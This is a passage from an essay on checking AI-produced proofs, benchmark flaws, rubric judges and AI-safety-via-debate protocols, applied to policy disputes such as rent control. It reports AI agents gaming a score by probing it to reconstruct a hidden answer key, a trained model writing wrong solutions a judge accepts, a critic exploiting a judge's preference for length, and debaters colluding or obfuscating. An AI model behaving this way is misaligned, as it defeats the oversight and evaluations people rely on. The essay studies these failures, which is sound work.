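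Checking that a formal proof answers the original question isn't always easy. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as rigorous mathematics. Five outside physicists checked the Lean code and were satisfied that it corresponded to the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI established only "weak existence". He quotes the official description of the problem, which doesn't accept weak existence as a solution unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. The two sides can agree on every line of the proof and still disagree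 about whether it solves the problem, and rerunning the checker can't settle that disagreement.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The task is to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong argument, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the written argument was still wrong.

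Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between paper and Lean code in OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five and reaches its bound by a different argument. The researchers say that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, not that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a good deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the proof, because the version they can read is the one that nobody has checked.

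When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the other results might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error broke the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

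Lean can't test whether a theorem was worth proving either. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant.

### Rewards from an automatic check

The automatic check that decides a game's outcome, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can also provide a reward for training a model, called a verifiable reward. The model attempts a problem many times, the check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In an early example, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, a language model wrote proofs in Lean and the researchers retrained it on the ones that worked. After eight rounds, it solved 41.2% of a standard set of problems, compared with a previous best of 29.3%.

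In software, the usual check is a set of tests that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, uses such tests to check fixes for 500 problems that programmers had reported in real projects. For each problem, a model receives the report and the code, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests. It succeeds only if every test passes.

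It was also often wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 problems make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark, even if all the unaudited problems were sound. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three, so models that fixed only the described bug failed.

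The flaws also gave an advantage to models that had memorized relevant material. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, evidently from training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. A benchmark like this still produces an exact score, but part of the score measures whether a model has seen the answer. OpenAI had paid for three expert reviews of every problem when it built the benchmark, so the flaws are hard to blame on carelessness.

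### Turning a judgement into a choice

Most open-ended work has no proof checker or test suite. One way to make it checkable is to rewrite the task as a multiple-choice question. For example, a researcher can collect two replies, record which one people preferred, and ask the model to choose between them instead of writing a helpful reply itself. A program can then compare the model's choice with the recorded preference. The check no longer covers the model's writing, or any reply better than the two collected. Any mistakes people made when choosing also carry over into the check.

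Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used choices of this kind to give a research problem a score. The problem comes from AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend: how can a weak supervisor train a model more capable than itself? They let a small language model label the training examples and trained a larger model on its labels, mistakes included. Their score was the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovered:

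score = (trained model − weak teacher) / (best case − weak teacher)

The best case is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For instance, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best case is 80%, a trained model that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75.

For *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic chose an alignment problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, which most such problems lack. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23 on that measure. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. These "Automated Alignment Researchers" reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

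The best method also worked on other data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. Another method improved results on mathematics but worsened them on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one idea on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this idea as the most effective one, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the trial didn't directly test the method behind the 0.97. Wen and colleagues tried only this idea and suspect they applied it poorly. Still, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

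The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some asked for a score, changed one answer, and asked again. Each question had only two options, so the version that scored higher had the right answer, and the agents could work out the hidden answer key one item at a time. On the coding problems, where the model had to say whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs. This gave the right answers but bypassed the weak teacher, whose supervision was the subject of the research. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

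### Marking against a written standard

A rubric allows a free-form answer. It lists what a good answer should contain, and a judge, often another AI model, marks the answer against each item. The total can then serve as a training reward. But the judge must be able to apply the items, and one such as "the conclusions follow from the evidence" is much harder to mark than a choice between two options.

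Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used AI reviewers in this way in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but for feedback rather than training. They gave the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the paper and the conference's review form, marked the drafts. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

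The reviewer with the form never recommended acceptance, however often the agents revised. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. When the criticism was fundamental, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as human experts. But the AI reviewers listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

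Both papers in the experiment were bad, so the results can't distinguish a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything. That leaves open whether such reviews would work as a reward, though Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality could drive rapid progress through training.

Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers gave the final verdict, scoring the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful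 signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would have introduced a different problem, because the same conference's decisions, though definite, have depended heavily on who was reviewing. In 2014 and 2021, it had two committees review the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run its review again.

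### Why two of the conversions held up

In TensorGame and Lean, the end state is what people wanted, at least once they have agreed on the question. Only a correct method for multiplying matrices can empty the table in TensorGame, however skilled the player, and a finished Lean proof proves its formal statement. Passing the tests in SWE-bench Verified is only evidence that a program works, and a high score on a pair of small models is only evidence that a training method is good. A stronger player finds more ways to produce such evidence without achieving the goal, as the agents with the hidden answer key did.

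Neither success needed an opponent, because the check could catch every error by itself. But someone had to define exactly what would count as success beforehand. Strassen and later mathematicians had already shown that a faster method corresponds to a shorter way of clearing the table, and the precise definition of VP ≠ VNP dates from 1979. Nobody could have defined success in advance for the two research questions, because deciding what evidence would settle them was a large part of the research.

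## Can the rules be fixed before the argument starts?

Policy questions have the same problem. Before two debaters can argue about whether a city should adopt rent control, someone has to decide exactly what the question is, what its terms mean, which answers the debaters may give, what counts as evidence, how long the debate lasts, and which side loses if neither convinces the judge (the burden of proof). Any of these decisions can change who wins.

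### Six decisions about rent control

Konstantin Kholodilin reviewed 112 empirical studies of rent control. According to the National Association of Home Builders' *New Review Spotlights the Unintended Consequences of Rent Control* (2024), he found that rent control lowers rents in the homes it covers, but also tends to reduce the supply of housing, raise rents in other homes, lower the quality of controlled homes and discourage people from moving. A debater defending rent control should therefore win if the question is whether it lowers rents in the homes it covers, but will probably lose if the question is whether it increases the supply of housing.

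There are many other questions to choose from. DIW Berlin's *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research* lists sixteen effects that researchers have studied, including homelessness, commute times and marriage. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, proposes weighing all the relevant effects and calling the policy sensible only if its net benefit is positive. That standard is reasonable, but adopting it settles part of the argument in advance, because a tenant facing eviction by rent increase may not accept that a large enough gain to strangers makes up for the loss of a home.

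The term "rent control" covers many schemes. Turner and Malpezzi, in *A review of empirical evidence on the costs and benefits of rent control*, point out that schemes differ in which homes they cover, how they treat new buildings and whether the rent resets when a new tenant moves in, so their effects can vary markedly. Information Press' *Redwood City rent control measure trails as San Pablo proposal advances* (2026) describes measures that two Californian cities voted on in November 2026. Redwood City's would have capped yearly increases at 5% or 60% of inflation, whichever was lower, and San Pablo's at 3% or 60% of inflation. Both applied only to homes built before February 1995. A debater could attack either measure with studies of schemes that cap rents in new buildings, and a judge who hears only the words "rent control" might not notice the difference.

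Rules of evidence can also change the verdict. In September 2026, the research firm Beacon Economics reported that rents in Santa Ana's controlled buildings had risen faster than in exempt ones, by 1.6 percentage points for one-bedroom flats and 2.6 for two-bedroom flats. A judge who admits this study may conclude that rent control fails even at its main aim. But according to New Santa Ana's *New study finds that rents rose faster in Santa Ana's rent-controlled units* (2026), an association of estate agents commissioned the study, and it compared older controlled buildings with newer exempt ones, whose rents may have differed for other reasons. A rule that admits only peer-reviewed research would exclude the study, while one that favours local evidence would rank it first.

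The rules determine which alternatives rent control is compared with. In California, a "no" would leave in place a state law that already limits yearly rent increases to 5% plus inflation, up to 10%. If the debaters may also propose a looser cap or subsidies for new homes, a measure that beats the present law may lose to one of those. Keeping the debate short probably helps the side with the simpler argument. A debater can say in one sentence that tenants will pay less, but needs several disputable steps to show that a cap today means fewer homes and higher rents elsewhere in ten years.

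The burden of proof often depends on which option the question asks people to approve. Salinas voters were asked whether to repeal their city's rent control, and 59% in the early count said no, according to Information Press' *Salinas voters reject Measure H to preserve rent stabilization*. Redwood City voters were asked whether to adopt their measure, and 56.79% said no, according to Information Press' *San Mateo County voters back transit tax and school bonds* (2026). The "no" votes kept rent control in Salinas and kept the new caps out of Redwood City. These were different electorates, and 58.59% of San Pablo voters in an early count said yes to stricter caps, so a preference for "no" can't be the whole explanation. There are still theoretical reasons to expect such a preference. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* shows, in a model of debates that range over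 several issues, that arguments against an option are more effective than arguments for one. Some arguments that count against both the status quo and a comprehensive reform still leave the status quo as the winner.

### Wicked problems and contested concepts

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, thought that even a very careful person could not make all six decisions neutrally. They taught design and city planning at Berkeley, and they argued that problems of social policy are "wicked", whereas science developed to deal with "tame" ones. One of their examples of a tame problem is finding a checkmate in five moves. The chess player knows what the task is and can tell when it is done, and a finite set of rules covers every situation that can arise.

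Four of the ten properties they list bear directly on games. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because what you need to know depends on the solution you have in mind. A planner who blames high rents on landlords will study leases, while one who blames a shortage of homes will study building permits. It has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Its answers are better or worse instead of true or false, and people with different interests will grade them differently. It also has no final test, because a policy keeps having consequences for decades.

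A designer can add a stopping rule by capping the number of rounds, but the cap ends the argument without resolving it. The other three properties are harder to handle. Simon, writing in the same year, thought a solver could supply the missing structure while working. Rittel and Webber would reply that in public policy, different people supply different structures, and nobody has the authority to say whose is correct.

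The philosopher W. B. Gallie described how this can happen with a single word in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He imagined a sport similar to skittles in which the champions are whichever team plays best, but there are no points or official judges. One team concentrates on bowling fast, another on bowling straight, and others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over everyone else. Everyone can agree on which team has the most supporters at any moment, but the other teams' supporters still don't accept that it plays best.

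Gallie calls a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about what that proper use is. People use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. What counts as the achievement can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie's examples include art, democracy and social justice.

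Gallie argued that the teams are playing the same game because they all learned it from the same model, some past team whose play they all admire, and each is trying to carry on what was best in it. He was answering the objection that they are playing different games under one name, in which case they could give each game its own name and stop arguing. For anyone writing the rules of a debate, this means that a definition can end a dispute over a word that merely confuses two ideas, but defining an essentially contested concept decides who wins. Gallie thought social justice had two rival descriptions, one based on what people have earned and the other on providing everyone who co-operates with the necessities of a worthwhile life. In a debate about "fair" rents, adopting the first description favours the landlord who invested in the building, while adopting the second favours the tenant.

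He thought such arguments could still be worthwhile, because they can rest on good evidence and the competition may improve every team's play. But he saw no equivalent here to the general methods that rival scientists share for choosing between hypotheses. Two excellent debaters could improve each other's cases for years without giving a judge any neutral basis for naming a winner.

### Fixing the parts that can be fixed

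A more hopeful view is that most wicked problems contain some tame ones, as designing a house includes designing its heating system. In the case of rent control, one tame question is whether average rents in the covered homes fell, relative to similar homes, within three years of the law. The terms are reasonably clear, there is a time limit, and data could settle it. Many people who disagree about rent control disagree partly about facts like this, and a debate could help them.

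However, the city could answer all such questions and still not know what to do. Someone would have to weigh the savings of present tenants against the homes that nobody built. The choice of parts can also bias the result, since rents are easier to measure than the security of knowing you can stay. And the parts interact, as Simon warned they do in a house. For example, how much a cap discourages building depends on what else the city allows.

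In July 2026, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that debaters can make more progress if they agree on how to weigh the arguments. In his draft procedure, *LLM-judged policy debates*, two people choose a precise policy claim and a large language model to judge it. The debaters and the model each write an initial position of perhaps 100 words, which may include a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words citing expert sources, and the model replies with its own analysis and a revised position. They go through this cycle three times, and the model's last position is the verdict.

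Hanson argues that language models repeat conventional wisdom when simply asked about policy, but can also state the expert findings that conflict with it. Three rounds should be enough to make a model address the conflict. Hanson also suggests training the judge beforehand on a framework that all participants accept, such as economic efficiency, so that they don't have to argue about the framework again.

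This fixes a good deal in advance, and two people who both care about efficiency could learn something from the verdict. It doesn't help a tenant and a landlord who disagree about what rents are for, because they could accept that one side wins on efficiency and still disagree about whether efficiency should decide. The procedure also places a hidden burden of proof on whoever disagrees with the judge, because the judge states its view first and they have to change it. One of Hanson's readers expected debaters to search for phrases that manipulate the model. Another disputed Hanson's claim that people are less likely to accuse language models of political bias than to accuse experts of it.

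### Settling a word's meaning late

Even when everyone accepts the question, a debater can exploit a word whose meaning is still open. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in OpenAI's tests of debate, which used people in place of AI systems. One debater defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle, the other defended a wrong answer, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions and changed the subject, and even very capable judges who spent about an hour weren't reliable.

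The team therefore made debaters break their arguments into short claims, choose one disputed claim, and argue about that in the next round. The last claim decided the debate. This made evasion harder but made ambiguous words more useful to a dishonest debater. In one small example, a liar says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar gets five by adding three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second count is wrong. The honest debater must choose between attacking the count and attacking the addition, and the liar can then adopt whichever meaning makes that step correct.

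A single question would expose the trick with primes, but the trick was much harder to expose in a problem about an iceberg that has an air bubble inside and floats in a full tub. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. Debaters had 250 characters for an argument, and the honest one often failed to explain this to the judge.

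Barnes and colleagues answered with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy isn't told which step is now under attack, so it can't tailor its meaning to defend that step. If it defines "between" to include 5, the honest debater attacks the addition, and if it excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the count. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. This again assumes players with unlimited computing power.

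People can't be copied as AI systems can, so the team proposed two alternatives for human debaters. One is to replay the debate from the disputed statement, which relies on good faith. The other, which they hadn't tested, is to question a teammate who has seen only the earlier part. A liar might also refuse to answer by claiming that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hoped that quoting the refusal would be enough for the opponent to win. They also suspected that the game has no stable solution, because each debater has to be unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others.

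A more serious problem for policy questions is that cross-examination establishes what a debater meant, not what the original question meant. In a reply to a reader, a member of the team was less sure how to define the question at the top of a debate, or whether its meaning could include things the person asking didn't yet know. For a wicked problem, the person asking may not yet know most of what matters.

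Their second repair changed what the judge decides. The judge now says whether a claim is more accurate and helpful with the opponent's objection attached or without it, rather than ruling the claim true or false. This helps when neither "true" nor "false" fits. One reader gave the example of whether viruses are alive. The answer depends on what "alive" means, and the sensible response is to explain the complications and drop the question. But the same reader pointed out that this doesn't work for a choice between two actions, because someone still has to choose. A judge can compare two answers on rent control without calling either true, but needs some standard for "better", which is what the two sides disagree about.

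The experiments avoided this problem. Barnes and colleagues wanted puzzles with one clearly right answer. They had trouble with several that looked promising, because while preparing the dishonest side they found a reasonable case for a different answer. Even a textbook physics puzzle can turn out to be underspecified, so a question about housing policy almost certainly will too.

### Rules for a listener with little time

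Even if everyone agrees on what matters and nobody can lie, the rules still affect how often the right side wins. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener who has to choose between two outcomes. Five aspects each favour one outcome or the other, which gives 2^5 = 32 possible states, and the correct outcome is the one that most aspects favour. Two debaters know the state, and each wants a particular outcome whatever the truth. They can only reveal aspects that favour their side, and the listener has time for only two arguments in total.

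If one debater speaks and any two arguments are enough to win, the listener errs in 10 of the 32 states, those where exactly two aspects favour the speaker. The listener can reduce this to 4 by dividing the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requiring both arguments to come from the same group. A speaker with three aspects in their favour always has two in one group, so a speaker who deserves to win still can. A speaker with only two often has one in each group and loses. If both debaters speak at once, with one argument each, the best possible rule leads to 5 mistakes.

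The best arrangement, with 3 mistakes, is for one debater to give an argument and the other to reply. The second speaker wins only with a suitable reply:

| First speaker's argument | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The first speaker wrongly wins when only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, favour them. They wrongly lose when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 do.

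Oddly, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other under this rule, although they carry equal weight. This is because the listener can also infer from a reply what the second speaker couldn't say. Someone who answers aspect 1 with aspect 3 has in effect admitted that aspect 2 favours the other side. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, the listener then puts the chance that the first speaker is right at 75%, compared with only 20% if the reply is aspect 2.

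People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine debating whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had cited a decline in Bangkok, and they had time to reply with an improvement in only one of Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, though a city's distance from Bangkok has no bearing on the question. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of another group chose Brussels.

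But the best rule is hard to put into words. The best reply rule that uses only the terms "Far East" and "not Far East" makes 7 mistakes, more than the simple one-speaker rule does. A designer may therefore have to choose between a rule that works well and one that debaters and judges can remember.

Letting the speakers make claims without proof helps more than refining the rule. If the first speaker may name three aspects without proving them, and the second wins by showing that any one of them is false, the listener never errs and sees evidence about only one aspect. The debate about primes works similarly. All these results depend on the listener knowing which five aspects count and weighting them equally. To learn anything from the model about rent control, people would first have to choose from at least sixteen effects and agree on how much each one matters.

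### AI judges and long rulebooks

The judge also has to understand a rule the way its writer meant it. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, AI judges applied 56 written rules, adapted from principles Anthropic released for Claude, to 5,000 real-world scenarios. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios.

A single judge can also give contradictory verdicts on the same case. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 500 scenarios in which a chatbot replied to a user. The models judged whether each reply broke any of 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models, both with all the rules together and with each rule separately. In one scenario, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and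 suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57.

Two answers conflict if the judge clears a reply under the whole rulebook but finds a violation when checking some rule on its own, or the reverse. Conflicts occurred in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some increase is expected, because a judge that checks 57 rules separately has 57 chances to find a fault. But Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts on each rule directly. The verdicts changed by more than chance would explain for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always became more lenient. When the models had to list a verdict for every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict nearly always matched the list. So the models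 combined their verdicts correctly but interpreted the individual rules differently.

Reading each rule separately isn't necessarily right. Courts often interpret one clause of a law in light of the others, and a rule about being concise may reasonably give way to one about being thorough. But courts do this openly, and the AI judges were also more lenient on rules that are supposed to be absolute, such as trying to prevent imminent harm. The experiment didn't involve debates, but a debate judge with a long list of instructions about evidence, relevance and burden of proof might well have the same problem, and the debaters couldn't know which instructions the judge was applying less strictly.

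Telling the models to go through the rules one by one made three more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better, cutting one model's rate of conflict from 70.9% to 37.5%. Liao and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules, using a game in which one AI system looked for scenarios that left the rulebook ambiguous and another revised the rulebook to deal with them. The two best revisions removed the conflict in 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios and introduced a conflict in 4.0%. Both added rules about which other rules take priority. Liao and colleagues say people should check any such revision, because a rulebook can become easier to apply consistently by coming to mean something its writers didn't intend.

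## What if one side's loss is not the other side's gain?

Even with a consistent judge, the rules must specify what each debater receives at the end. In the 2018 design, whatever one debater gains, the other loses. This can seem needlessly harsh, since it seems natural to reward both debaters if both give good answers and to penalise both if they leave the judge baffled.

### Why the debaters can't share a reward

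Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the judge would reward both whenever both sounded honest. This could lead to a bargain that Kovařík and Carey describe as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Suppose Alice gives a false answer that sounds right, and Bob gives one that is consistent with it. Both get the reward if Bob keeps quiet, so he gains nothing by exposing the lie, and he may lose his reward if the judge starts to doubt him too.

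Penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate has a similar effect. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and Bob notices a real flaw in Alice's answer that is hard to explain. If he stays silent, he has an even chance of winning, so his average score is 0. If he raises the flaw, he'll win 45% of the time, lose 35% of the time, and leave the judge confused 20% of the time. If confusion counts as a draw, raising the flaw is worth 0.45 − 0.35 = +0.10 on average. If both debaters lose a point for confusion, it's worth 0.45 − 0.35 − 0.20 = −0.10, and Bob does better to say nothing.

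When payoffs are opposed, Bob loses whatever Alice gains from his silence. This remains true if the same debaters meet many times. Irving and colleagues note that in a repeated zero-sum game, treating each debate separately is at least as good as any scheme for trading favours. Later theory has kept the zero-sum assumption. For example, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate as a two-player zero-sum game.

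Some evidence from training suggests that an opponent with opposed payoffs helps. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the model worked alone as Alice, and her reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that accepted her solution. In the debate version, Bob (the same model in another role) wrote a critique before the judge voted, and his reward was the remaining share. Their rewards always added up to 1, which gives the same incentives as a total of zero.

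When Alice trained alone, she learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob criticising her, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% alone, and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers. Bob's criticism raised peak accuracy only slightly, but staying at that peak matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

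Exactly opposed payoffs stop Bob and Alice from fooling the judge together, but they don't stop one of them from doing it alone. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but also kept Bob from explaining some objections properly.

### Disputes without a clear winner

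A zero-sum debate rewards one debater even when neither deserves it. If both answers are wrong, the judge can only pick the less bad one. If both are defensible, the verdict may depend on style. Two debaters who defend opposite extremes may never mention a compromise or an intermediate probability. If the dispute is about values, the winner may be the debater whose values the judge shares.

Irving and colleagues' main reply is that the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. This works well for compromises. If the judge would prefer a rent cap that exempts new buildings to both a strict cap and no cap, a debater can propose that cap and win, so the opponent's best response is to propose it too. It also works for probabilities, as long as the rules accept "about 70%" as an answer.

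Debate works less well when both answers are wrong. In theory, either debater could have won by giving the right answer, so both should be wrong only if neither knows it or neither expects the judge to accept it. But if they give the same wrong answer, neither gains much by attacking it, since that would also damage their own case. Almost all the protection against a shared error therefore comes from the incentive to choose the right answer before the argument begins.

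For questions that are too hard, Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat this claim, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice couldn't answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge found impossible to compare with it.

Suppose, for example, that a debate over a board game can last only 100 moves, and Alice says this isn't enough to show who wins. The two then play, with Bob trying to win within 100 moves and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, he has refuted her; otherwise, she has justified not knowing who wins.

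Deciding how readily the judge should accept pleas of ignorance is hard. If the judge accepts them too easily, the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know the answer. Researchers would notice that, but they might miss the opposite mistake, where Alice should have admitted ignorance but Bob couldn't convince the judge of it. For a question like rent control, a well-defended "that depends on whether you care more about present tenants or future ones" may be the most honest answer available, but the city council would still have to decide which group to favor when it votes.

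Many arguments also combine several pieces of weak evidence, which is a problem when one exposed flaw loses the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence. They thought this needed testing because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### The debater who is behind

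A Go player who is losing will often start a large fight. This worsens the expected score but gives the player some chance of winning, and a narrow loss is worth no more than a heavy one. Irving and colleagues expect the same in debate. A debater who is behind may search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, which is useful, or may try a lie that will probably fail. Kovařík and Carey also expect losing debaters to complicate the debate on purpose.

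Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores could discourage a losing debater from making wild claims. The judge would give Alice a score from −1 to 1, and Bob its negative. Suppose Bob can argue safely and lose narrowly, scoring −0.1, or make a wild claim that has a 20% chance of scoring +0.2 and an 80% chance of scoring −0.9. If only winning counts, he should make the claim, because he is sure to lose if he argues safely. With graded scores, the claim scores 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.68 on average, which is worse than −0.1, so he should argue safely.

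But graded scores don't discourage every kind of confusion. A judge who can't follow the debate will probably give a score near zero. If Bob would otherwise score −0.6, he gains by making the debate impossible to follow, and the gain doesn't depend on luck. Graded scores also require more from the judge, and Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to get such scores from people.

### Preferences that go in a circle

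Sometimes there is no best answer for the debaters to find. Suppose a judge compares three housing policies, two at a time, on three criteria, and prefers the one that does better on at least two.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting tenants | A | B | C |
| Encouraging new building | B | C | A |
| Cost to the city | C | A | B |

The judge prefers A to B because A protects tenants better and costs less. By the same method, the judge prefers B to C and C to A.

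If the debaters speak in turn, the second speaker always wins. If Alice says A, Bob says C; if she says B, he says A; and if she says C, he says B. The argument about holidays, in which Alice can win only by naming the best destination, assumes there is a destination Bob can't beat. Irving and colleagues require only that the judge can rank pairs of destinations, but those rankings also have to form one consistent order.

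If the debaters answer simultaneously, as in Kovařík and Carey's model, neither has the advantage of speaking second, but there is still no best answer. The game becomes like rock, paper, scissors, because a debater who favours any one policy will lose to an opponent who learns to expect it. Optimal play is therefore to choose each of the three policies at random with equal probability. A user who asked the trained model for advice would get a randomly chosen policy, presumably with a persuasive argument for it.

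Graded scores only change how often each policy is chosen. Suppose the judge prefers policy A to B by 0.6, B to C by 0.3 and C to A by 0.1. In optimal play, a debater then picks A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%. Each policy's probability is proportional to the strength of the judge's preference between the other two. So the model would usually recommend C, even though the judge prefers B to C and only slightly prefers C to A.

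The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the same problem for groups in 1785. With three voters in place of the three counts in the table, each voter has a consistent ranking, but majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If three voters each rank three options at random, majority preferences are circular in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for individual bias in debate, but such a panel can have circular preferences even when each judge's own preferences are consistent.

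Researchers could at least detect a cycle, because the result would depend on who spoke last. Irving and colleagues propose playing each debate twice with the order reversed, or asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If every new statement near the end still changes the judge's mind, the debate isn't working.

### A debate about hidden numbers

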